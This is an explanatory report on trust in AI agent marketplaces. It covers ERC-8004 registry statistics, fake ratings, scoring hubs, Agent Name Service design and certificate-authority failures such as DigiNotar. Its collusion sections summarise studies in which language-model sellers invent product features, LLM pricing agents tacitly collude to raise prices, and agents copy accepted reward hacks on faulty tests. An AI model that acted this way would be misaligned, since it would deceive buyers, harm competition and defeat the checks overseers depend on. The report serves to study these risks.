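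Buyers that share preferences can spread their choices by picking at random among suitable providers. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could handle a request, then had a program pick one at random. Almost every tool on the small model's lists was suitable, and the lists included 89 per cent of the suitable tools. This made the tested model's choices much more even. The furniture company's agent could do something similar by sending its test questions to all eleven data sellers and choosing at random among those that pass.

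Testing doesn't remove the problem of false identities, however. If one business runs six of the eleven sellers and all of them pass, it will get 55 per cent of the queries.

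## What open agent registries look like in practice

ERC-8004 lets anyone list an agent for a small fee and lets almost anyone rate it, with no built-in trust anchor. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 173,473 registrations between its launch in late January 2026 and 13 May, across Ethereum and two blockchains with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. Few of the listings or ratings would help a buyer choose an agent.

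### How ERC-8004 records agents and ratings

To join, a seller of shipping records sends a transaction to the Identity Registry, a program on the blockchain. The registry issues a numbered token, and whoever holds the token owns the listing. The token can point to a registration file with the seller's name, a description and the addresses where buyers can reach its services. The seller can add this file later or leave it out. The seller can also sell the token, and the ratings then pass to the new owner.

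After a purchase, the furniture company's agent could leave feedback in the Reputation Registry. The feedback consists of a number, two optional labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to evidence such as a payment receipt. The agent can revoke its rating later, but the record stays visible. The registry rejects ratings from the owner or operator of the agent being rated. It doesn't check whether other raters have dealt with that agent, so an owner can rate their own agent from a second account.

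De Rossi and colleagues originally required a seller to authorise each client before the client could leave feedback. Sellers could have refused to authorise likely critics. They could still have authorised fake customers, a problem De Rossi and colleagues acknowledged in a later draft. The version now in use has no such requirement.

The registry doesn't calculate an official score either. It has a function that averages an agent's ratings, but the buyer must supply the list of reviewers to include, and to do that safely it must already know which reviewers to trust. The purchasing agent is a newcomer and has no such list. The standard leaves this problem to outside scoring services. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, had not opened on any of the three chains by mid-May.

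### Mostly empty listings

Most of the listings lead nowhere, as the figures from Xiong and colleagues show.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Gini coefficient of ownership | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.708 |
| Share owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

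Only about 12,000 listings, or 7 per cent, have a valid file that declares a service, and some of those services don't work. ASPERN's *rating changes*, a page from a company that analyses agent markets, reports that 279 of 2,088 agent hosts returned a successful response in a test on 30 November 2026.

Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, found that only 67 of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum had a declared service. Of those, 19 also had a description, at least one rating and a listing on another chain. The sample comes from the opening rush, when more than 13,000 agents registered on Ethereum in a day, so it probably contains more speculative listings than later periods do.

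### Owners and wallets

The Gini coefficients are not enough to conclude that a few owners dominate on Ethereum and Base, or that ownership on BSC is widely spread, because a wallet can represent many sellers and a seller can have many wallets.

Some of the largest wallets belong to platforms that register agents for others. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another platform, Olas, keeps 605 agents in one shared contract, each linked to a different service. Mafrur and Khusumanegara warn that developers, testers and infrastructure providers may hold many agents in a market's early days.

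BSC has the opposite problem. The same description, of a trading agent that works across several blockchains, appears on 49,187 listings. Nearly all of these are on BSC, where they make up more than half of all listings. They could belong to thousands of customers of one platform or to one owner with thousands of wallets, and the Gini coefficient would be low in both cases.

How concentrated ownership looks also depends on the measure. In the sample of 10,000 Ethereum agents, ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.863, which suggests extreme concentration. But the largest wallet holds only 7.8 per cent of the agents, and the HHI is about 340, well within the range for a dispersed market.

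Even an accurate measure of ownership would say little about trust, because no buyer relies on agents that nobody hires.

### A few busy reviewers

Ratings come from a small group of reviewers. On BSC, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 feedback records, an average of 387 each. In the sample of early Ethereum agents, one reviewer wrote 645 of the 980 records, and the HHI for reviewer concentration was about 4,360. Only 18 of the 628 rated agents had more than one reviewer.

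More recent counts, which cover more blockchains, show a similar pattern. By 1 December 2026, ten addresses had written 34 per cent of the 911,582 ratings that ASPERN had read, and 92 per cent of rated agents had only one reviewer. In October, ASPERN's *Overview* put these figures at 42 and 81 per cent. The changes may not be a trend, because ASPERN's count of registrations rose from 0.9 million to 2.4 million in those six weeks, and some of that increase may come from wider coverage.

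The ERC-8004 registry is meant to help agents judge each other, but they rarely do. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* mapped the feedback on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026. About 95 per cent of agents had no reviewers, and only 35 agents had more than four. Ordinary accounts wrote most of the feedback, and ratings by registered agents were rare. The true number of agent ratings could be higher, because an agent that posts from an account missing from its listing would look like an ordinary user.

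Replying to OB-David's post, one reader suggested that agents may be working together without recording it on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that Ethereum's fees probably discourage feedback, and pointed out that Base has much more of it. But Xiong and colleagues have reason to doubt most of the feedback on Base.

### Tracing reviewers through their funding

A new blockchain account needs some of the chain's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer back to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers that shared a source of funds, on one chain or across several. For example, if account A funded B and B funded C, then B and C share a source.

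| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

If the flags are right, most rated agents on BSC and Base have no genuine ratings. But a shared source of funds doesn't prove fraud. A platform may give each new customer a wallet with enough money for the first few fees. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and they will look like one group unless researchers recognise the account. Xiong and colleagues call the flagged reviewers Sybils in their conclusions, but their method identifies only "candidate" campaigns, a term *AgentValve* also uses.

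The few ratings with payment receipts show how hard the flags are to interpret. On Base, 770 records include a receipt, and flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of them, the same share as among records with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues matched 669 of the receipts to real payments, so flagged reviewers must have supplied more than 600 of these. A forger could have copied the receipts from the public record, since the registry doesn't check them, or made small purchases to obtain them. But some of these reviewers could be real customers whose wallets came from the same platform.

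The method can also miss fraud. It excludes money that arrives through a smart contract, a program that holds and sends funds, because many unrelated people may use the same one. In one of the most suspicious cases, a single operator used such a contract to fund 80 wallets on Base, and each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100. Of the 80 wallets, 79 never made another transaction.

Reviewers' behavior is therefore better evidence than their funding source, though it doesn't always reveal a motive. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of the chain's feedback. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70, an odd choice for anyone promoting an agent. Among BSC agents that kept some feedback after filtering, the median change in score was a rise of nine points. This looks more like an automated rating program than sellers praising themselves.

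Ethereum fits the usual pattern of fraud better. Filtering lowered scores there by a median of 11 points, and by 16 points for agents that declared a service. Buyers are most likely to consider agents with a declared service, so those agents would benefit most from false praise.

### Ratings that don't add up

Even honest ratings would be hard to combine, because reviewers use the same field for different things. On Ethereum, some ratings with the label "review" run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. On Base, the field contains revenue figures in 730 records. An agent that averaged all these numbers could rank a seller highly because someone had entered its revenue in the field.

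The score field also accepts almost any number, positive or negative. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that a handful of false ones would still distort their averages. Half of the agents that Xiong and colleagues tested needed at most one extra score of 100 to reach an average of 90. Posting a rating costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and a quarter of a cent on Base.

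Reputations don't carry over between chains either. Among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, scores on the two chains were almost uncorrelated (0.05). A buyer can read both records but can't tell which, if either, is right.

These results agree with the theory that ratings from identities that are free to create mean little unless some reviewers count for more than others. The 76 reviewers on BSC would be trust hubs if buyers relied on their scores, but nobody has shown that buyers do. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether false ratings changed which agents got hired or caused losses.

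The remedies could concentrate influence more than the current system. Xiong and colleagues recommend linking each rating to a verified payment or task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses, so requiring one would leave a much better group of reviewers, but at most about 190 of them. Xiong and colleagues would also limit how much each reviewer or funder can affect a score, which would stop a few heavy buyers from dominating the group.

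### Markets that handle the payment

Some agents find work through marketplaces that also handle payment. By 1 December, ASPERN had counted 441,561 jobs between agents on Base, as well as 1,687 suppliers on the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a marketplace there. On Olas, 158 suppliers had delivered work, and ASPERN had recorded about 3.6 million payments for requests. These totals don't show whether a few suppliers dominate.

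Buyers are better documented. In ASPERN's data, 1,413 addresses, about 1.4 per cent of all paying addresses, account for 64 per cent of agent payments. Nearly two-thirds of paying addresses had paid only once. A reputation system that weighted each payment equally would therefore mostly reflect the choices of a small group of frequent buyers.

ASPERN's figures need some caution. Between October and December, its count of addresses that had ever paid fell from 572,437 to 97,593, and its total for money settled between agents fell from $1.0 million to $170,215. Running totals can't shrink, so ASPERN must have changed what it counts.

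ACP also has a payment hub, a single escrow contract for the whole market. Buyers can choose among many suppliers, but every purchase relies on that contract and the people who maintain it. Of the 669 receipts that Xiong and colleagues matched to payments, 668 led to this contract.

The contract's public record could be valuable evidence of reputation because it shows which clients hired which suppliers and whether they released the money. But ACP suppliers' payment addresses did not match any wallet listed in ERC-8004, so a buyer that finds a supplier in the registry can't easily look up its paid work. Whoever reliably connects the two records will have better evidence than the registry's ratings.

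### The rise of outside scorers

Several companies are already trying to interpret the raw data. Xiong and colleagues mention Helixa, which ignores the registry's averages and calculates its own score for agents on Base. Quicknode's *Trustless agents* (2026) explains that the company's registry explorer gives less weight to feedback from wallets with little history. ASPERN's *Counterparty check* combines the registry with records from several payment systems and reports separate measurements instead of an overall score.

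How a scoring service treats reviews can greatly change an agent's standing. *Agent8*, a page from the scoring service RNWY, shows an agent with about 1,200 reviews. RNWY flagged coordinated reviews, removed them, and gave the agent 61 points out of a possible 95 based only on its ownership history. RNWY warns that the agent may have benefited from the reviews, been their victim, or had nothing to do with them. A buyer that only counts reviews would see a popular agent, even though RNWY's filtering leaves it with no usable reviews.

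So far, none of these services is clearly a trust hub. They use different methods, and there are no public figures on how many buyers follow each one. Buyers would also have little evidence for choosing a scorer by its reputation. For example, ScoutScore, which rates services on 439 x402 domains, is itself registered as an agent, but it had received no feedback about two months after it joined, according to Quicknode's *Agent #26282*.

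A scorer could become a hub more quickly by reaching buyers and sellers through a product they already use. RNWY's *AI Agent Trust Scores*, a survey by a company that promotes its own score, describes a partnership between the identity company Trulioo and Worldpay, a payment processor that handles more than 50 billion transactions a year. Trulioo's system classifies agents as verified, unknown or suspicious and blocks the suspicious ones. If Worldpay applied it to all its payments, a huge number of businesses would depend on Trulioo's judgement without having chosen it. Like the Agent Name Service, such systems mainly check identity rather than quality.

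Standards could also push buyers towards judging agents in the same way. A draft Ethereum standard proposes a single risk score from 0 to 100 for agents in ERC-8004, to make them easier to compare. In the discussion of ERC-8004 itself, by De Rossi and colleagues, one participant had already objected that a single registry would force agents to find each other in only one way. A single score would be more restrictive, because buyers would share a method of judging agents as well as a place to find them.

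The choice of scorer matters more when software pays automatically. *AgentValve* warns that a buyer that turns a public score directly into a payment decision puts no limit on its possible losses. The furniture company's agent could limit its losses by using scores only to shortlist sellers and then testing them.

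## Whether trusted hubs make collusion easier or harder

Whether a trusted hub makes collusion easier or harder depends on the kind of collusion. A scoring service that filters out suspicious reviews, as some now do for ERC-8004, makes it harder for reviewers and sellers to trade false praise. The same service could help sellers keep prices above the competitive level by publishing the prices a cartel needs to check that its members are complying. It could also collude with sellers itself, by coordinating them or by giving better scores to those that pay.

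### What a hub can see

The furniture company's purchasing agent may find ten good reviews of a data seller and have no way to tell that one person wrote them all. A payment company that serves the whole market could notice that the ten accounts use the same bank card and have praised the same forty sellers. Some of this checking is possible without a hub, and researchers have used public records to flag ERC-8004 reviewers that share a source of funds. But only the company that runs a service can see its customers' cards and login addresses.

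A hub can also decide who rates whom. If a dishonest ring makes up 5 per cent of a large pool of testers and the hub picks three at random for each seller, the ring will have a majority less than 1 per cent of the time. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a paper on academic peer review, concludes that growth makes random assignment more protective, but letting reviewers bid for papers defeats this protection. Customer reviews are more like bidding, because members of a ring can choose to buy from each other.

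### Paying reviewers to be honest

A hub that can't check a review can still compare it with other reviews of the same provider and pay the reviewer accordingly. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, give the example of a plumber whose reputation suggests a 75 per cent chance of good work. A customer who gets good work should raise that estimate to 87 per cent for the next customer, and one who gets bad work should lower it to 39 per cent. The hub pays for a review only if it matches another customer's, with $1.54 for a good review and $2.62 for a bad one. If the other customer is honest, honesty pays $1 more than lying:

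| The customer's experience | Expected pay for a good review | Expected pay for a bad review |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Customers earn about $1.40 each on average if they report honestly, $1.54 if they all agree to praise the plumber whatever happens, and $2.62 if they all agree to complain.

Comparing each review with several others makes such agreements less attractive. With four reviewers, Jurca and Faltings pay $6.29 for a good review if exactly two of the other three are good, and $12.37 for a bad one if exactly one of the other three is good. Unanimous praise then earns nothing, and a tiny extra payment rewards anyone who breaks ranks. But if all the reviewers can agree in advance on different roles, no payment scheme can rule out every stable agreement to lie. Smaller coalitions are easier to resist:

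| Who colludes | What the payments can achieve | Largest coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewers who keep their own payments | Each does best by being honest, whatever the other colluders do | Half of reviewers in theory, about a third at reasonable cost |
| One party with several identities | Its reviews add up to the right number of good and bad experiences | Usually all but one reviewer, but costs soar above half |

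These limits assume that everyone outside the coalition is honest. They also offer little protection in an open registry, where one party could easily control 99 reviewers in 100. The payments therefore need a trust anchor that limits false identities. They must also exceed what a seller would offer for a lie. A $2 bribe would defeat the plumber scheme unless the hub more than doubled every payment, which is hard to justify for a two-cent query.

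The scheme also fails if reviewers know all the other reports before submitting their own. ERC-8004 publishes feedback as it arrives, so later reviewers can read earlier reviews. A hub could keep reviews sealed until all are in. A public program could do the same if reviewers posted their reviews encrypted and revealed them later.

### Penalties for sellers that lie

Sellers can also make false claims about their own products. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up markets in which 30 language models sold products from real brands. Each seller saw some of a product's true features and wrote a listing. Under pressure to win sales, sellers told to be honest still invented 43 to 93 per cent of the features they added, depending on the model and the wording. Language models acting as buyers strongly preferred listings with invented features.

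The platform in this market sees complaints but not the truth, and some complaints are mistaken. Each round, a seller's reputation r, between 0 and 1, recovers slightly and then falls by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The allowance τ is about 7.5 per cent, so an honest seller with a few mistaken complaints is not penalised. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess complaints is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for a seller with the lowest rating. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each lie by a trusted seller leads to fewer complaints.

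Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 89 to 96 per cent under five others. Liars lost sales, which protected buyers, but the penalty alone barely changed how much the models lied. They lied much less when a fall in reputation also led their software to add a note asking them to reconsider what they had changed. With a lasting version of the note, the share of invented features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. But a platform controls only the penalty, and a dishonest seller could leave the note out of its software.

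Yang and colleagues left collusion among sellers to future work. Colluding sellers could file false complaints against a competitor, and the resulting penalty would hurt a top-rated competitor most.

### How software keeps prices high

Sellers usually compete by undercutting each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can avoid this without communicating or having instructions to collude. Two programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each kept a table of how profitable every price had been after every combination of prices in the previous round. The researchers measured collusion as

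Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the sellers together earn as much as a monopolist would. The programs reached 0.7 to 0.9. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting too, and both gradually returned to high prices. Programs that couldn't remember past prices earned little more than the competitive profit.

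Language models can reach high prices much faster than algorithms that need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, so the danger is less remote than it looked. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and showed them up to 100 rounds of past prices. Within 300 rounds, the agents reached prices well above the competitive level, and one version of the instructions produced near-monopoly profits. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. Some agents wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, and when the researchers inserted such a sentence into an agent's notes, it charged more. Fish and colleagues report in the paper's August 2026 version that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

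The number of sellers and what they know about each other can make a large difference. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested both, using models based on DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two, both aiming for long-run profit | 22% |
| Two, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| Two, one aiming only for immediate profit | 10% |
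| Two, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

These results suggest that a rating system that left buyers with three trusted sellers instead of five could raise prices, even if every rating were honest.

However, having more sellers does not guarantee competition. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers with cheap models from four companies. On the scale that Calvano and colleagues used, markets of Claude sellers reached 0.79, Gemini 0.72 and DeepSeek 0.24. GPT sellers gained nothing, but only because they raised prices past the most profitable level. Mixing the models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from the single-model results, while markets that included Claude were less so.

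### Records that help buyers and cartels

Cartel members need to know when one of them cheats, just as buyers need to know when a seller does. In Lee's market, four sellers that all charge the monopoly price of 2.05 earn 0.20 each per round. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 per round until the others respond. Suppose all four then return to the competitive price for good and earn 0.08 each per round. If each seller values next round's profit at 95 per cent of this round's, cheating is profitable only if it stays hidden for about 12 rounds or more. A registry that published every payment immediately would expose the price cut in the first round, so the cartel would be more likely to hold.

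Sellers can already learn each other's list prices by asking for a quote, so public payments matter mainly because they reveal secret discounts. Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon lets sellers' software look up current and past prices of any product.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the form of the information can matter too. Models that set a price every round using full histories, including competitors' prices, could keep prices high even for identical products. Models that received summaries of their own profits, and revised their strategy less often, moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding competitors' prices.

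Better data could also weaken a cartel. Fisher (2025) mentions theoretical models in which more accurate forecasts tempt members to cut prices when they expect high demand. But this argument concerns demand forecasts, while a public payment record would also expose the price cuts.

Buyers mostly need to know whether a seller's data was accurate, not what each customer paid. A registry could therefore publish accuracy results immediately and payments later, or only as totals. But calculating the personal scores that Ramji and colleagues propose requires data on individual payments.

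### When the hub takes part

In competition law, a hub-and-spoke cartel is one in which competitors coordinate through a common partner rather than directly. The EU's Court of Justice considered one in its 2016 Eturas judgment. About 30 Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through the Eturas online booking system. In 2009 its administrator told them in a message that the system would limit discounts to 3 per cent. The Court held that judges could presume that any agency aware of the message had joined in, unless it had, for example, objected publicly, told the authorities or kept offering larger discounts. Proof that the message was sent was not enough to show that an agency knew about it. An agent registry could send a similar message to software whose incoming messages nobody reads, and it is unclear whether a court would find that the owners knew about it.

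A hub can also prevent collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which two language models decided how much of each product to make and could collude by dividing the products between them. Severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs without rules. Telling the models not to collude made no reliable difference. When a program monitored the public market results, imposed penalties from a published list and logged every decision, severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs. Unlike that program, a commercial hub often has a stake in the outcome.

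*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform that could rank six sellers by quality or by what they paid for prominence. The buyer was a formula with biases like those of language models, such as a preference for products at the top of the list. The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error what earned them the most. Together they reduced the buyer's benefit, measured as quality minus price, by 37 per cent compared with an honest ranking. When only the sellers learned and the platform kept ranking by quality, the buyer gained about 10 per cent, because better sellers could afford more promotion. The platform and sellers never agreed to collude, so ordinary collusion law might not apply. If most real buyers use models with similar biases, a platform could exploit them all with the same ranking.

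The conflict of interest is more direct when sellers pay for their own ratings, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies. A strict rater may lose customers even if nobody offers it the kind of bribe that Strausz studied. Competition among raters can make this worse. Suppose five honest raters each wrongly approve one bad seller in ten, and their mistakes are independent. A bad seller that tries all five and publishes only its best result has a 41 per cent chance of getting an approval. A single rater would prevent sellers from shopping around, but buyers would have no alternative if it became too lenient. A market could instead require raters to publish failures as well as approvals. It could also collect fees from all sellers and use them to pay raters chosen at random.

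### Cheating by imitation

Dishonest behaviour can also spread without any agreement. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules required agents to report the fault and forbade writing code just to pass the test. The results below come from several experiments, all of which used GPT-5.6 Luna.

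| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating rates also differed greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

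The most worrying result for a market is the effect of the "accepted" label. If a registry gives a high score to a seller that has gamed its tests, other agents that can see how the seller did it may copy the method, and withdrawing the score may not stop them. Warnings also work better before a cheat has been labelled accepted. In one experiment without labels, a single warning cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning because the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting any work.

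The experiments don't show that sellers would form cartels. The agents had no customers, prices or reputations to protect, and copying a cheat requires no agreement. Honest agents also couldn't pass the faulty test, while honest sellers can usually win some business. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat.

### A different answer for each kind of collusion

Hubs probably make false praise harder, as long as they can limit false identities and don't depend on income from the sellers they rate. The evidence suggests that they make price collusion easier when they publish individual payments quickly or steer buyers towards a few sellers, although an independent hub could use the same information to punish collusion. Favouritism is the form of collusion that concentration makes most dangerous, because a hub with no serious competitors can sell places in its rankings without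 losing many buyers. A public scoring formula would help buyers detect favouritism, but they also need another service to switch to.

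## Oversight through hubs and the risk of a single failure

If a data seller cheats the furniture company, someone has to find out who owns the seller, keep the evidence and stop the seller from cheating others. A purchasing agent can't do much of this alone, but a large registry or certifier can, and regulators can hold it to account. This is the main argument for a few strong hubs instead of many weak ones. The main argument against them is that a hub's failure harms everyone who relies on it. Certificate authorities are a good test of both arguments, because browsers have supervised them for years and sometimes removed them.

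### The case for a few accountable hubs

A hub can check once that a seller is a real business, so a thousand buyers don't have to. It can keep complaints on file when the seller changes its name and exclude a fraudulent seller from the whole market in one step. It also gives regulators someone to address. A court can order a registry to remove a listing, but would struggle to give orders to the anonymous accounts that post ratings on a blockchain.

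Small buyers may have the most to gain from oversight through hubs. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Jennifer Tang, lead author of the think tank's report on AI agents, argues that leaving consumers to judge agents for themselves is unsustainable and that outside evaluators will have to help. She adds that withdrawing an agent's access works only if someone notices it misbehaving, and smaller companies often can't monitor agents well enough. A hub could spread the cost of monitoring over many customers.

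The best-known supporters of shared identity checks have a stake in their adoption. Sine warns that without a common identity layer, each large platform will build its own closed market. His company, GoDaddy, sells domain names, and every agent in the Agent Name Service (ANS) needs one. Andrew Shikiar, writing for the World Economic Forum, wants every agent to have a verifiable identity, spending limits set by a person, and a way for that person to withdraw its authority. He heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and proposes extending the passkey approach to agents.

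Neither of them defends a monopoly. Shikiar writes that no single company should try to vouch for every agent, and both want open standards. But an open standard doesn't determine how many companies will run the services built on it. GoDaddy describes the registration authority in its ANS registry as the "central orchestrator" and runs it on the company's existing infrastructure.

### How the Agent Name Service links domains, certificates and logs

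*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala et al., 2026) begins with a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An ordinary website certificate shows that someone controls the invoicing agent's domain, but not that the domain belongs to the supplier. The supplier might also change the agent's software after an audit without telling anyone.

Suppose one of the eleven data sellers wants to register version 1.0.0 of its agent. It sends its domain name, the version number and at least one service address to a registration authority, which automatically checks that the seller controls the domain. The seller then receives two certificates. One comes from an ordinary certificate authority and secures connections to the domain. The other comes from a private authority and names this version of the agent.

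The registration authority then enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record that accepts additions but no changes or deletions. The log turns each entry into a short code called a hash, then combines the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole log. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. The operator needs to supply only about 30 hashes to prove that an entry is among a billion others, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one.

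The seller also adds records to its domain that point to the log entry. The purchasing agent can now choose how much to check:

| Level | What the buyer checks |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The ordinary website certificate |
| Silver | The same, and that the certificate matches a fingerprint in the domain's records |
| Gold | The same, and that the registration is in the transparency log |

When the seller changes its software, it has to register a new version. The domain stays the same, so a scoring service can carry over the agent's reputation. If a different operator takes control of the domain, the registration authority must revoke the old registration.

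All this establishes less than Sine suggests. He writes that ANS lets a business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, but Courtney and colleagues say only that it proves which version the seller declared and when. They leave checks on the running software to future work, so a seller could register one program and run another. ANS might also miss the change of ownership in Sine's example, where a supplier buys the agent its customers use. If the supplier bought the whole company that owned the agent, the domain's records might still name the same owner. Since proof of a legal business identity is optional, a fraudster with a convincing domain name could also pass the Gold check.

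Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that trust flows through "two chokepoints", the registration authority and the log. The same company may run both, and could then forge a registration with no one to contradict it. Their main safeguard is to copy the log's final hash regularly to an independent public ledger. This would expose an operator that rewrote old entries, but not one that entered a false registration.

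Several registration authorities could share the task, but Courtney and colleagues list such a federation as future work. Their draft expired in October 2026. In November, ANS became a Linux Foundation project with a technical steering committee, a specification in seven documents and 11 supporting organisations.

### How DigiNotar failed

DigiNotar was a Dutch company, founded by notaries in 1998, that issued certificates for websites, electronic signatures and government services. It looked accountable because a regulator had registered it to issue legally binding signatures and an outside firm regularly tested its security. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed what happened to the company for the Dutch government.

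On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers. Two weeks later the intruder passed through other machines on the network to reach the servers that issued certificates, which had no direct connection to the internet. These servers were in a physically secure room, but Prins (2011) found in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* that they all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them.

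The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Investigators later counted 531, for names including Google, Facebook and the CIA. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when a routine test that had stopped working was restored and showed that the certificates issued did not match the office records. The company revoked the false certificates it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. It didn't tell Mozilla, even though some of the certificates were for Mozilla's website.

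DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google. Attackers used it in August to intercept traffic from about 298,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran, and could probably read users' e-mail. When a browser checked whether the certificate was still valid, DigiNotar's server returned "good", the standard reply for any certificate the company hadn't revoked, including those it had no record of.

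A Gmail user finally raised the alarm on 28 August, after Google's Chrome browser blocked the false site. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, but visitors to most other websites had no such protection. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, and browser makers began removing the company from their lists of trusted certificate issuers.

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains that the Dutch government first asked for an exemption for its own certificates, then withdrew its assurance that they were safe. Computerwoche reported that the interior minister told citizens not to log in to government websites until the sites had new certificates. On 3 September a director acting for the state took charge of DigiNotar's operations. The regulator ended the company's registration on 14 September, and a court declared it bankrupt six days later.

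Official registration and security tests did not prevent or reveal the break-in at DigiNotar. The company's records were not much help afterwards either, because they were on the same servers as the certificate software and the intruder had altered them. Investigators could never establish how many false certificates existed. Accountability did help once the failure was public, because the state could take control of the company within a week, whereas nobody could have taken control of PGP's volunteer key servers.

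### Why a large authority is harder to remove

A careless authority of any size endangers every website, but removing a large one disrupts many more sites. Under the Chrome policy described in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), an authority's value to users must exceed the risk of keeping it. If two authorities are equally careless, the one that serves more sites is more likely to pass this test.

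Symantec was the third-largest certificate authority, with about 17 per cent of the market, when browser makers decided in 2017 to remove it after many problems with its certificates. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the transition followed a long public debate. Google first proposed that Chrome start rejecting the oldest certificates in August 2017, but the final plan delayed this until April 2018 for most users. eWeek's *Google Sets Deadline to Replace Symantec Website Certificates* (2017) notes that site owners could get replacements from Symantec itself, which planned to issue them through an independently run partner.

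Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary had less time to negotiate. Google announced in May 2025 that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from both because they had repeatedly broken the rules and failed to make promised improvements. Chunghwa had wrongly issued 12,911 certificates in 2024 and then resisted demands to revoke them, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

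| Authority | Reason for removal | When browsers stopped accepting new certificates | What happened to existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | A break-in and an attack in progress | Within days | Rejected within days, after a brief exemption for the government's |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Numerous problems with its certificates | December 2017 | Rejected in stages during 2018 |
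| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated rule-breaking | Two months after the announcement | Accepted until they expired |

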